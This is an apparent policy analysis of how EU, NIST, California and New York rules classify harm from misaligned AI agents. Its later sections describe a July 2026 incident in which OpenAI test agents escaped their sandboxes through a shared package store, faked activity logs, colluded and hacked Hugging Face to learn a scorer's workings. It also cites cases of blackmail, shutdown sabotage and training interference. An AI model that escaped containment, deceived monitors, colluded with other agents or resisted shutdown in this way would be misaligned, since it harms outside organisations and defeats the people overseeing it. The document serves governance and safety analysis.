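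OpenAI's framework covers disloyal models under loss of control, which it defines to include evading the controls of a developer or user, and conduct that would be extortion or theft if a human did it. The blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 experiment would meet that definition. At the second of OpenAI's three risk tiers, a model can insert hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review and exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive to. A security department would consider such a model a capable insider. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and the framework concerns severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

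Anthropic makes a similar division. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's law and other regulations, has a risk category for "AI sabotage and loss of control", and Anthropic's summary lists the protection of model weights separately. The word "sabotage" is closer to the language of insider threats than OpenAI's category is, but this is still a category of risk from the model, separate from the list of threats to the weights.

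Older company policies help to explain the habit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies from 12 companies, describes security for model weights as measures to keep out "unauthorized actors". That term doesn't cover an agent that a company has authorised to work on its training systems. The code's definition of insider threats was meant to change this thinking by including models. In their public summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic have so far adopted the sandboxes more readily than the idea that a model can be an insider threat.

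### The support agent under the code

The company that lost 4,000 customer records has no duties under the code, because it uses a model rather than providing one. The result would be much the same if the model's developer had been running the agent for its own customer support. The agent would have had access to sensitive resources, and sending the records to a data-cleaning service might well count as a hostile operation. But Commitment 6 protects models and their infrastructure, not customer lists, whichever of the four causes was behind the leak.

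If the file had contained the model's weights, the code would cover all four cases. The injected email is an attack by an outsider, and the backdoor is the kind of tampering that checks of training data should find. An agent sending out its own weights to finish a task is self-exfiltration, and an agent sending them to a mistyped address is accidental model leakage. The code covers the uncompromised agent much more clearly than Article 15 does, but only when the asset is the model's weights.

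The reporting rules may also cover leaks of customer records. A leak of personal data can infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the model's provider might have to report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, or within five if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. A leak of 4,000 records might not be serious enough to trigger either deadline. The provider would also have to learn of the leak, most likely from the support company. Under the code, providers should tell their customers how to report incidents, but it can't oblige customers to report them.

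After a reportable incident, the provider would have to look for the root cause in the model's inputs and outputs, and reconsider its risk assessment if the incident undermined that assessment. One agent's bad plan for closing a complaint probably wouldn't undermine it, but the same tendency might if thousands of companies had connected the model to their customer databases.

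## The US standards institute's question about uncompromised models

The EU code covers a disloyal model mainly when the model's own weights are at risk. In January 2026 NIST raised a wider possibility, that a model nobody had tampered with might endanger any data or systems it can reach. It did so in a request for information, a public notice that US agencies use to gather evidence before writing guidance. The request came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models and develops voluntary guidelines. The public had until 9 March to reply.

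### Three risks from the model inside an agent

NIST confined the request to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, for instance by deleting a file or sending a payment. It excluded ordinary chatbots, as well as people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks. It also set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty login systems, to concentrate on the risks that come from having a machine learning model inside. It listed three:

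- Adversarial attacks, either in training, when an attacker can poison the data, or in use, when the model may read hostile text such as a prompt injection.
- Backdoors that somebody has deliberately placed in a model.
- Uncompromised models whose behaviour may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example because they game specifications or "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

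NIST's announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, describes a risk from uncompromised models that exists "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

To apply this category, an investigator has to establish that nobody compromised the model and that its behaviour threatened one of the three security properties. The investigator doesn't have to show that the model meant harm. The wording avoids the difficulty created by the word "hostile" in the EU code. It also fills a gap in NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment, which had no obvious place for the support agent that sent 4,000 customer records to a data-cleaning service.

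The focus on effects also leaves out much misalignment. CAISI has found specification gaming in its own work and built a tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. In one form of cheating that NIST describes, an agent solves a task with information it wasn't meant to have. NIST's category would apply if the agent opened a protected answer file, which breaches confidentiality, but not if it found the answer on a public web page, which endangers no one's data.

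### What the questions ask about

The request contains 24 lettered questions. None mentions misalignment or specification gaming, and only one names a type of attack, giving resistance to prompt injection as an example of a control. About half use the phrase "threats, risks, or vulnerabilities" or a close variant, which covers problems with any cause. By a simple count, then, the questions show little bias towards attacks.

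The request's wording tends to present AI agents as the target of threats. Its first question is about threats "affecting AI agent systems", and similar phrases recur. A misaligned agent, by contrast, is a threat to somebody else's data. The summary at the top of the request, which is as far as many people will read, mentions only hijacking, backdoors and "other exploits".

Some of the questions apply well to uncompromised models. In one, NIST asks how far developers have got with ways to undo a deployed agent's "unwanted actions". A company would want to undo a harmful transfer whatever caused it. This is one of the nine questions NIST asked busy respondents to answer first. Another covers human approval for consequential actions. A respondent could have written an entire reply about misalignment, but NIST did little in its questions to encourage this.

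### Extending the existing frameworks

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive replies for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank. Respondents agreed most on the threat of indirect prompt injection. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Respondents including Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations wanted NIST to add material on agents to documents such as SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls.

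NIST's own summary of the replies supports this. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting for agents, that agents bring new threats, and that security worries are holding back adoption.

On controls, the case for extension is strong. The replies most often recommended least privilege, isolation and supervision of the agent while it runs. Several companies also wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, mainly to guard against attackers. Two replies cited research in which adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking more than 90% of the time. Enforcement outside the model also restrains an agent that hasn't been compromised.

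Definitions are harder to extend. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definition of a security incident doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The statutory definition covers events that jeopardise one of the three properties "without lawful authority", and an agent using its own valid password arguably has authority. But the definition also covers violations of security policy, and most companies have a policy against sending customer data to strangers, so the complaint may be a little overstated for the support agent. It is stronger when an agent does something harmful that no policy forbids.

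### Unreliable agents that are not misaligned

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that an uncompromised model can threaten security simply by being unreliable, even if it has no wrong aim. The researchers focused on uncompromised models because they expected most respondents to write about attacks and backdoors.

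The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and normally gave an agent each task five times. They used 12 metrics, grouped under four headings:

| Heading | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, each time |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
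| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| Safety | How often it breaks set limits, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and how bad the results are |

The same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Agents often handled real technical faults well but could fail when someone reworded an instruction. Most could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail, so they could not judge when to ask for help. On open-ended tasks, their ability to make this distinction had not improved in 18 months.

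Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they have more ways to approach a task. These results predate the models of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how reliable current agents are.

In the researchers' example of unreliability, an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. They call this a vulnerability because the agent enforces the company's policies inconsistently. That seems right where an agent decides who gets access to something, since a person it refuses can just ask again. But a wrongly granted refund is mainly a loss of money. If every erratic decision counted as a security failure, the security department would be responsible for most of the mistakes a company's software makes.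 The "safety" measurements suggest a more sensible boundary, because they separate harmless errors, such as a result in the wrong format, from deleted production databases and unauthorised purchases.

The researchers' comparison with older kinds of engineering is more persuasive. They point out that the car industry has a standard for systems that behave unsafely even when every component works as designed. That describes the support agent fairly well, since nothing in it had broken.

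The researchers think agents that run critical infrastructure without supervision will probably need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and in March they judged that no agent came close. They would accept a much lower rate from an assistant whose work a person checks before it takes effect.

Reliability tests can miss misalignment, however, because a model can misbehave consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, interfered with its team's training run in nearly every trial that Lynch and colleagues ran. A model that recognised the test and behaved well throughout would also score very highly for consistency.

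### The synthetic insider threat

*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, deals with misalignment much more directly. It divides the threats from agents into five categories. Three are mostly about attackers: hostile text that changes what an agent does, how much damage an attacker can do with a hijacked agent, and login credentials that last too long and give too much access. Another is unexpected behaviour that emerges when many agents interact, even if each behaves as its designer intended.

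The remaining category is the "synthetic insider threat", an agent that pursues a misaligned goal using access its owner gave it. Mallah argues that such an agent would be harder to detect than a human insider. It has no colleagues who might notice it acting strangely, and it can gather data and passwords in small steps that each comply with the rules. The skills that make it useful within an organisation would probably also help it evade the organisation's monitoring.

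Mallah goes too far in calling this agent "entirely invisible" to conventional detection. An account that normally looks up one order at a time and suddenly exports 4,000 records is exactly what a monitoring system ought to flag. The argument works better for slow accumulation, and here the advice is practical. Testers should watch an agent over a long period, without its knowledge, to see whether it does any of the following:

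- collects more data or credentials than its work requires
- shapes what its overseers get to see
- sets up something that would survive a shutdown
- underperforms when it suspects a test

Employers could watch for most of these in people too.

The evidence for such behaviour comes from tests. Mallah cites an evaluation by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 runs, and wants NIST to treat findings like this as a baseline. These findings are good evidence that a model can resist its operators, though they do not establish how often deployed agents do so. They are enough to justify the recommendation that organisations treat advanced agents as "untrusted by default".

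Mallah's view of frameworks is closer to the majority's than this might suggest. The reply endorses least privilege and the other principles in NIST's existing documents, and asks for extensions specific to agents. But it identifies gaps that new controls alone would not fill. The existing frameworks assume that software responds predictably to its inputs. They also don't settle whom an agent should obey when instructions from its user, developer and platform conflict, or cover groups of agents. The Princeton researchers similarly think that SP 800-53 addresses adversaries but doesn't fully address unreliability. If they are right, NIST could add extensive guidance on agents and still have a threat model that starts with an attacker.

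### What NIST has published since

At a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management*. The first was attacks on AI, in which an adversary compromises the security properties of an AI system. The second was misuse or malfunction, defined as harm "aside from compromise of security properties". They put reward hacking and specification gaming under malfunction, along with hallucinations and chatbots that encourage delusions.

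Under this division, a database leak by an uncompromised agent fits neither category. It compromises a security property, so it doesn't count as a malfunction, but it involves no adversary, so it doesn't count as an attack. A working definition elsewhere in the slides might cover the leak, because it includes any event that jeopardises the three properties "without lawful authority" and doesn't mention an adversary. Still, the two categories leave out precisely the kind of case that NIST described in its January request, for which Cihon was the contact person. The plan for malfunctions also concentrated on harm to national security and public safety, which would exclude most leaks of customer records.

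The division lasted. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the workshop's report on 2 November, again separates attacks on AI systems from harms due to "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". ("SI" stands for super intelligence. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use that term in place of artificial intelligence.)

The issue of uncompromised models came up again in October, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). That summer, several companies' models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. It introduces the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls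 or security measures. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take those actions. Actions that result from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor therefore don't count.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system causes the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which the problem affects a system or information. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. This distinction corrects an imbalance in the January questions, which mostly treated the agent as the target.

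The test also changed, from behaviour that threatened confidentiality, integrity or availability in January to behaviour that crossed the operator's limits in October. That can include an unauthorised payment or misuse of a machine. Neither version requires proof of intent. The October definition also covers "implicit" policies, so an operator doesn't need to have foreseen and banned the exact action. There is a separate term for near-misses, which would apply if somebody had stopped the support agent just before it sent the file.

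The agencies recommend controls that the replies had asked for, such as least privilege, restricted network access and ways to stop an agent quickly. But they also tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", an assumption security teams normally make about intruders. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Mallah had made a similar argument in March, reasoning that an agent able to deceive people might also deceive an AI supervisor but can't deceive a fixed rule.

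NIST's other work still focuses on attackers. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its next taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, with a new index of attacks on agents. Like the 2025 edition, the draft starts from the attacker, so an agent that acts without one does not fit naturally into it. Comments close on 18 December.

NIST is also preparing overlays for SP 800-53, which adapt its general controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October, lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The only outline it lists so far is for predictive AI, which might be used to score loan applications. The overlays will aim to protect the three security properties, so they could cover uncompromised models, but they will also draw on the 2025 taxonomy of attacks.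 The agent overlays will show whether NIST has included the January category in the controls that organisations use.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents. In its reply, Ericsson had called agents "new insiders" in the same context. Limits on authorisation restrain any agent, but a misaligned agent will pass an identity check as easily as an obedient one.

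### The leaked customer records

The January request and the October guidance would classify the four possible causes of the support company's leak as follows.

| Cause | January request | October guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in an email | Adversarial attack | Not a control incident |
| Planted backdoor | Backdoor, and also data poisoning | Not a control incident |
| The agent's own plan to use a data-cleaning service | Uncompromised model | Control incident, if significant |
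| Mistyped address | Probably uncompromised model | Unclear |

The mistyped address fits the January category if the Princeton researchers are right that a model needn't be misaligned to belong there. It is harder to place under the October definition, because the manager did tell the agent to send the file, though not to that address, and it is hard to call one wrong letter an "uninstructed action".

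NIST describes the agent's own plan more accurately than Article 15 of the AI Act or the EU code does, and it covers customer records as well as model weights. But NIST's request only asked for information, and the October guidance is voluntary and only "may" apply to companies that deploy agents. If the company followed the guidance, it would limit the agent's access, collect evidence, strengthen containment before restarting the agent, and notify the affected parties and the government. These steps would not correct the model itself, which the company probably can't do anyway.

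The company might also be unable to tell whether it had suffered a control incident, because it would first have to rule out a hidden instruction or a backdoor. It should stop the agent in either case, so this uncertainty matters less for the immediate response than for incident statistics, where an undetected injection would count as misconduct by the model.

Even voluntary guidance may affect whether a court finds the company negligent. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use published NIST standards as a benchmark for reasonable care, and they expect the standards to appear in government contracts and insurance terms.

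## California and New York: separate clauses for weight theft and for the model's conduct

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the US think tank AEI. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code's definition of insider threats covers both people who steal model weights and models that act against their developers, whereas the California and New York laws deal with the two in separate provisions.

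The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer approaches ten topics. The law mostly leaves the content to the developer. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to check their claims.

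### Weights in one clause, conduct in another

One of the ten topics is cybersecurity. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Another is catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

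The cybersecurity clause protects only weights, however small the harm from their theft. The internal-use clause could cover almost anything a model does inside the company, but only if the risk is catastrophic. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same figures.

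The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The comparison with a human criminal avoids the question of whether a model can commit a crime. But extortion and theft normally require intent, which raises a problem like the one with "hostile" in the EU code. The sensible approach is probably to ask what intent a court would infer if a person had done the same things.

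The internal-use clause addresses the model's own conduct more directly than anything in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. It explicitly covers a model that evades its overseers, even when no attacker is involved.

### Whether a model can be an "internal party"

If a model could count as an internal party, the cybersecurity clause would cover a model that copied its own weights or tampered with another model's, even if this posed no catastrophic risk.

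SB 53 doesn't define "party", but elsewhere in the law the word refers to people or organisations, such as the third parties who assess a developer's risks. The legislators wrote "frontier model" when they meant the model, as in the internal-use clause three items later. So on the ordinary reading, "internal parties" covers employees and contractors but not models.

The opposite reading has some support, because the law directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes and the legislature's findings list loss of control as a danger. A court could also treat the engineer who runs an agent as the internal party. This works if the engineer told the agent to copy the weights, but it is hard to say that the engineer transferred anything if the agent decided to copy them by itself.

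The ordinary reading seems stronger, but a developer can resolve the question for itself by stating in its framework that models count as insiders. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so the statement would become enforceable, and a cautious legal department might leave it out for that reason.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template meant to satisfy both the EU code and SB 53, covers weight theft and the model's conduct separately. It puts insider-threat measures under the protection of weights, and misalignment and deception under loss of control.

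### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers must tell the state about "critical safety incidents", which SB 53 defines with four items.

| Subject | What must happen | Harm or risk required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
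| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |

The catastrophe item covers both human misuse, such as a terrorist using a model, and the model's own conduct, such as evading control.

The weights item doesn't mention parties, so it would cover a model that copied itself out of storage more easily than the cybersecurity clause would. But copying a file rarely injures anyone, and the item requires a report only after an injury. If a spy stole the weights of the best model in California, the developer would have nothing to report under this item until someone was hurt.

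SB 53's whistleblower rules use a wider definition, in which property damage is enough and the model need not be a frontier model. The rules protect employees whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents, so the wider definition helps determine who is protected. It doesn't widen what the company must report.

The deception item is the only one that treats the model as its developer's adversary. It requires no injury, but the model must deceive the developer, not just a customer. The model must use the deception to subvert controls or monitoring, which may exclude an agent that merely reports unfinished work as complete. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so most of the experiments on misaligned agents would not qualify.

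The condition about catastrophic risk is probably the hardest to apply. A developer that catches its model falsifying a log has to decide whether the incident demonstrates a materially greater chance of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. If the developer decides it doesn't, the state may never learn of the incident.

California officials had to apply the definition after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

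That explanation doesn't address the deception item, which requires no injury and excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow's conclusion may still be right, but only if this conduct didn't demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk.

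### Deadlines and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give a cause, whereas the EU code requires a root cause analysis. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. This omission matters most for deception, because a developer that has deleted the agent's records can't reconstruct what the agent did to its monitors.

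Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. For them, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

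It is also hard to tell who is complying. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers an allegation that OpenAI broke the law with a model release in February. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments became law in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* repeats California's four-part definition of a critical safety incident and its thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also defines "person" as an individual or one of various kinds of organisation, which excludes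 a model.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The "reasonable belief" test is useful when nobody yet knows whether an attacker or the model caused the harm. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

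Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must send it quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, unless it agrees to a different schedule. That office and the attorney general share enforcement, and private individuals can't sue under the Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have covered more. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says that a "safety incident" under the bill could be a model autonomously doing something no user requested, or a critical failure of technical controls. Another item covered theft, unauthorised access and "escape" of weights together. Each required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but not an injury. This definition was closer to the EU code's approach and, for misaligned models,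 better than the one that replaced it.

### Attempts to change or override the laws in 2026

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made the request in August, having previously opposed the law. SB 53 requires an annual review of some definitions, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), from 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom separately asked for advice on extending that definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that developers had recently reported.

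*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the resulting recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, state baseline standards, mandatory independent testing, and state power to order a model's shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, already included outside audits and a kill switch.

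These are still proposals, though Newsom now plans an order to help agencies prepare before new laws pass, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). He did sign two laws on AI auditors in September, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In November, California also sued OpenAI over the July break-ins.

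Shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order that PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes as an attempt to take control of AI regulation from the states. Moses adds that a Justice Department task force targets California's AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

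Federal officials are designing their own reporting system. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

This could affect the state laws because both let regulators accept a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. Even a guidance document can qualify, and a developer that opts into it breaks state law by not following it. A federal standard built on NIST's "control incidents", which require no injury, could therefore bind developers that chose it, though few would have much reason to choose the stricter standard.

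### Who answers for each clause

A company will naturally give the cybersecurity clause to its security department and the internal-use clause to the safety team that tests its models. The security department needs an inventory of the weights and records of who or what copied or changed them. It can establish that a file left the company's systems even if it doesn't know why. The safety team needs tests of what the model can do and tends to do, transcripts of its work, and an estimate of how a failure of oversight could lead to a catastrophe.

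To identify deception, someone has to compare the logs with what the model told its developer, then judge what the difference implies about catastrophic risk. Neither state's reporting rules assign that job to anyone, so a security team could attribute the difference to a faulty log and close the case before the safety team hears of it.

There are good reasons to treat weight theft and the model's conduct separately. Stopping thieves and assessing a model's tendencies take different skills, and a separate clause let California's legislators name the model without stretching the word "party" to cover it. The division works less well for conduct by the model that falls short of a catastrophe and doesn't involve the weights.

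The research agent that secretly made sure a training run would have no effect is hard to classify. It prevented a weight change that its team had authorised, rather than making an unauthorised one. A training run also isn't obviously a form of "controls or monitoring", unless its purpose was to make the model safer. If this happened in real use, both departments could reasonably conclude that it was outside their clause.

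### The customer database

The company whose support agent leaked 4,000 customer records has no duties under either law, because it didn't train a frontier model. If a large frontier developer had been running the agent for its own customers, it still would not have to report the leak, because no weights left the company, nobody was hurt, and the loss was far below $1 billion. This would be true whether the cause was an injected email, a backdoor, the agent's own plan or a mistyped address.

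The answer might change if the agent had also hidden the transfer from the developer's monitoring. The developer would then have to consider whether the same behaviour in an agent with access to something more dangerous would show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If the file had contained unreleased weights, California's cybersecurity clause would cover the injected email and the backdoor, because an outsider caused the transfer. It would probably also cover the mistyped address, with the manager who requested the file as the internal party. It would cover the agent's own plan only if a model can be a party. In any of these cases, the developer would have to report the loss of the weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it led to injury or catastrophe, or if the agent's deception met the separate test.

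## The July 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the rules applied to them

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from two developers got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, so regulators had to apply these rules to real incidents. In the larger incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside investigator have each published an account of it.

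### From a test environment to Hugging Face's servers

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to attack a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. They were instructed to hack the target but not, as KQED put it, to "leave the building".

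Every agent worked in a sandbox without a direct internet connection, but agents got out through an internal store of software packages that the sandboxes shared and from which agents could install the tools they needed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in the store in May, and some used a flaw in it to reach the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. OpenAI made fixes in early July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave notes, and they soon reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

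Once online, the agents found exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the company's data-processing servers, take credentials for other services and download four private code repositories. They also modified a private repository, though the change never reached Hugging Face's products. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

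Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company thought the agents might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or on an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Both guesses assume a human attacker, and the company didn't raise the possibility that the agents had escaped from a developer's own test.

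OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own agents either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

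### What the agents were trying to learn

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of why the agents did this. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' written reasoning.

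OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated through the package store, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit didn't let anyone into the target. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked, and hoped to learn this from records of other runs on Hugging Face.

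METR concludes that the agents were motivated more by learning about the scorer than by stealing answers. OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, as an attempt to find the solutions online. METR's explanation seems better, since the agents could already calculate the flags. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that worried the agents, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags, without accessing Hugging Face.

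The agents were also fairly well organised. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own scores, choosing ones that were running out of budget. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but treated helping the other agents as enough reason to take part. But the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong quotes an agent that judged another agent's uploads to be malicious and decided not to participate.

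OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers also relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. One commenter on LessWrong argued that OpenAI should have allowed the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

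On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) treats the two companies' incidents as parallel cases, and the European Commission has done the same. The cause was also uncertain in Anthropic's case, and the company revised its first explanation in September.

### Insiders at OpenAI, intruders at Hugging Face

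At OpenAI, the agents started out as insiders. The company had given them a shared credential for the package store, which was all they needed to set up the first message board in May. They were using authorized access for a purpose nobody had intended. At Hugging Face, the same agents were outsiders, even though they logged in with real users' credentials, because those credentials were stolen.

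Most security rules work well when applied to Hugging Face, the company that was attacked. Article 15 of the EU AI Act refers to "unauthorised third parties", which describes the intruders accurately because they belonged to another company. However, the article would bind Hugging Face only as the provider of a high-risk AI system. Data protection law also requires a company to secure the personal data it holds, whoever the intruder is. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials without needing to know who or what had attacked it.

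Criminal law is less useful to Hugging Face. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A model can't be a defendant, and OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended. A prosecutor would have to find a person who intended the access.

AI developers' safeguards against human misuse also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face ran the analysis on a downloadable model instead.

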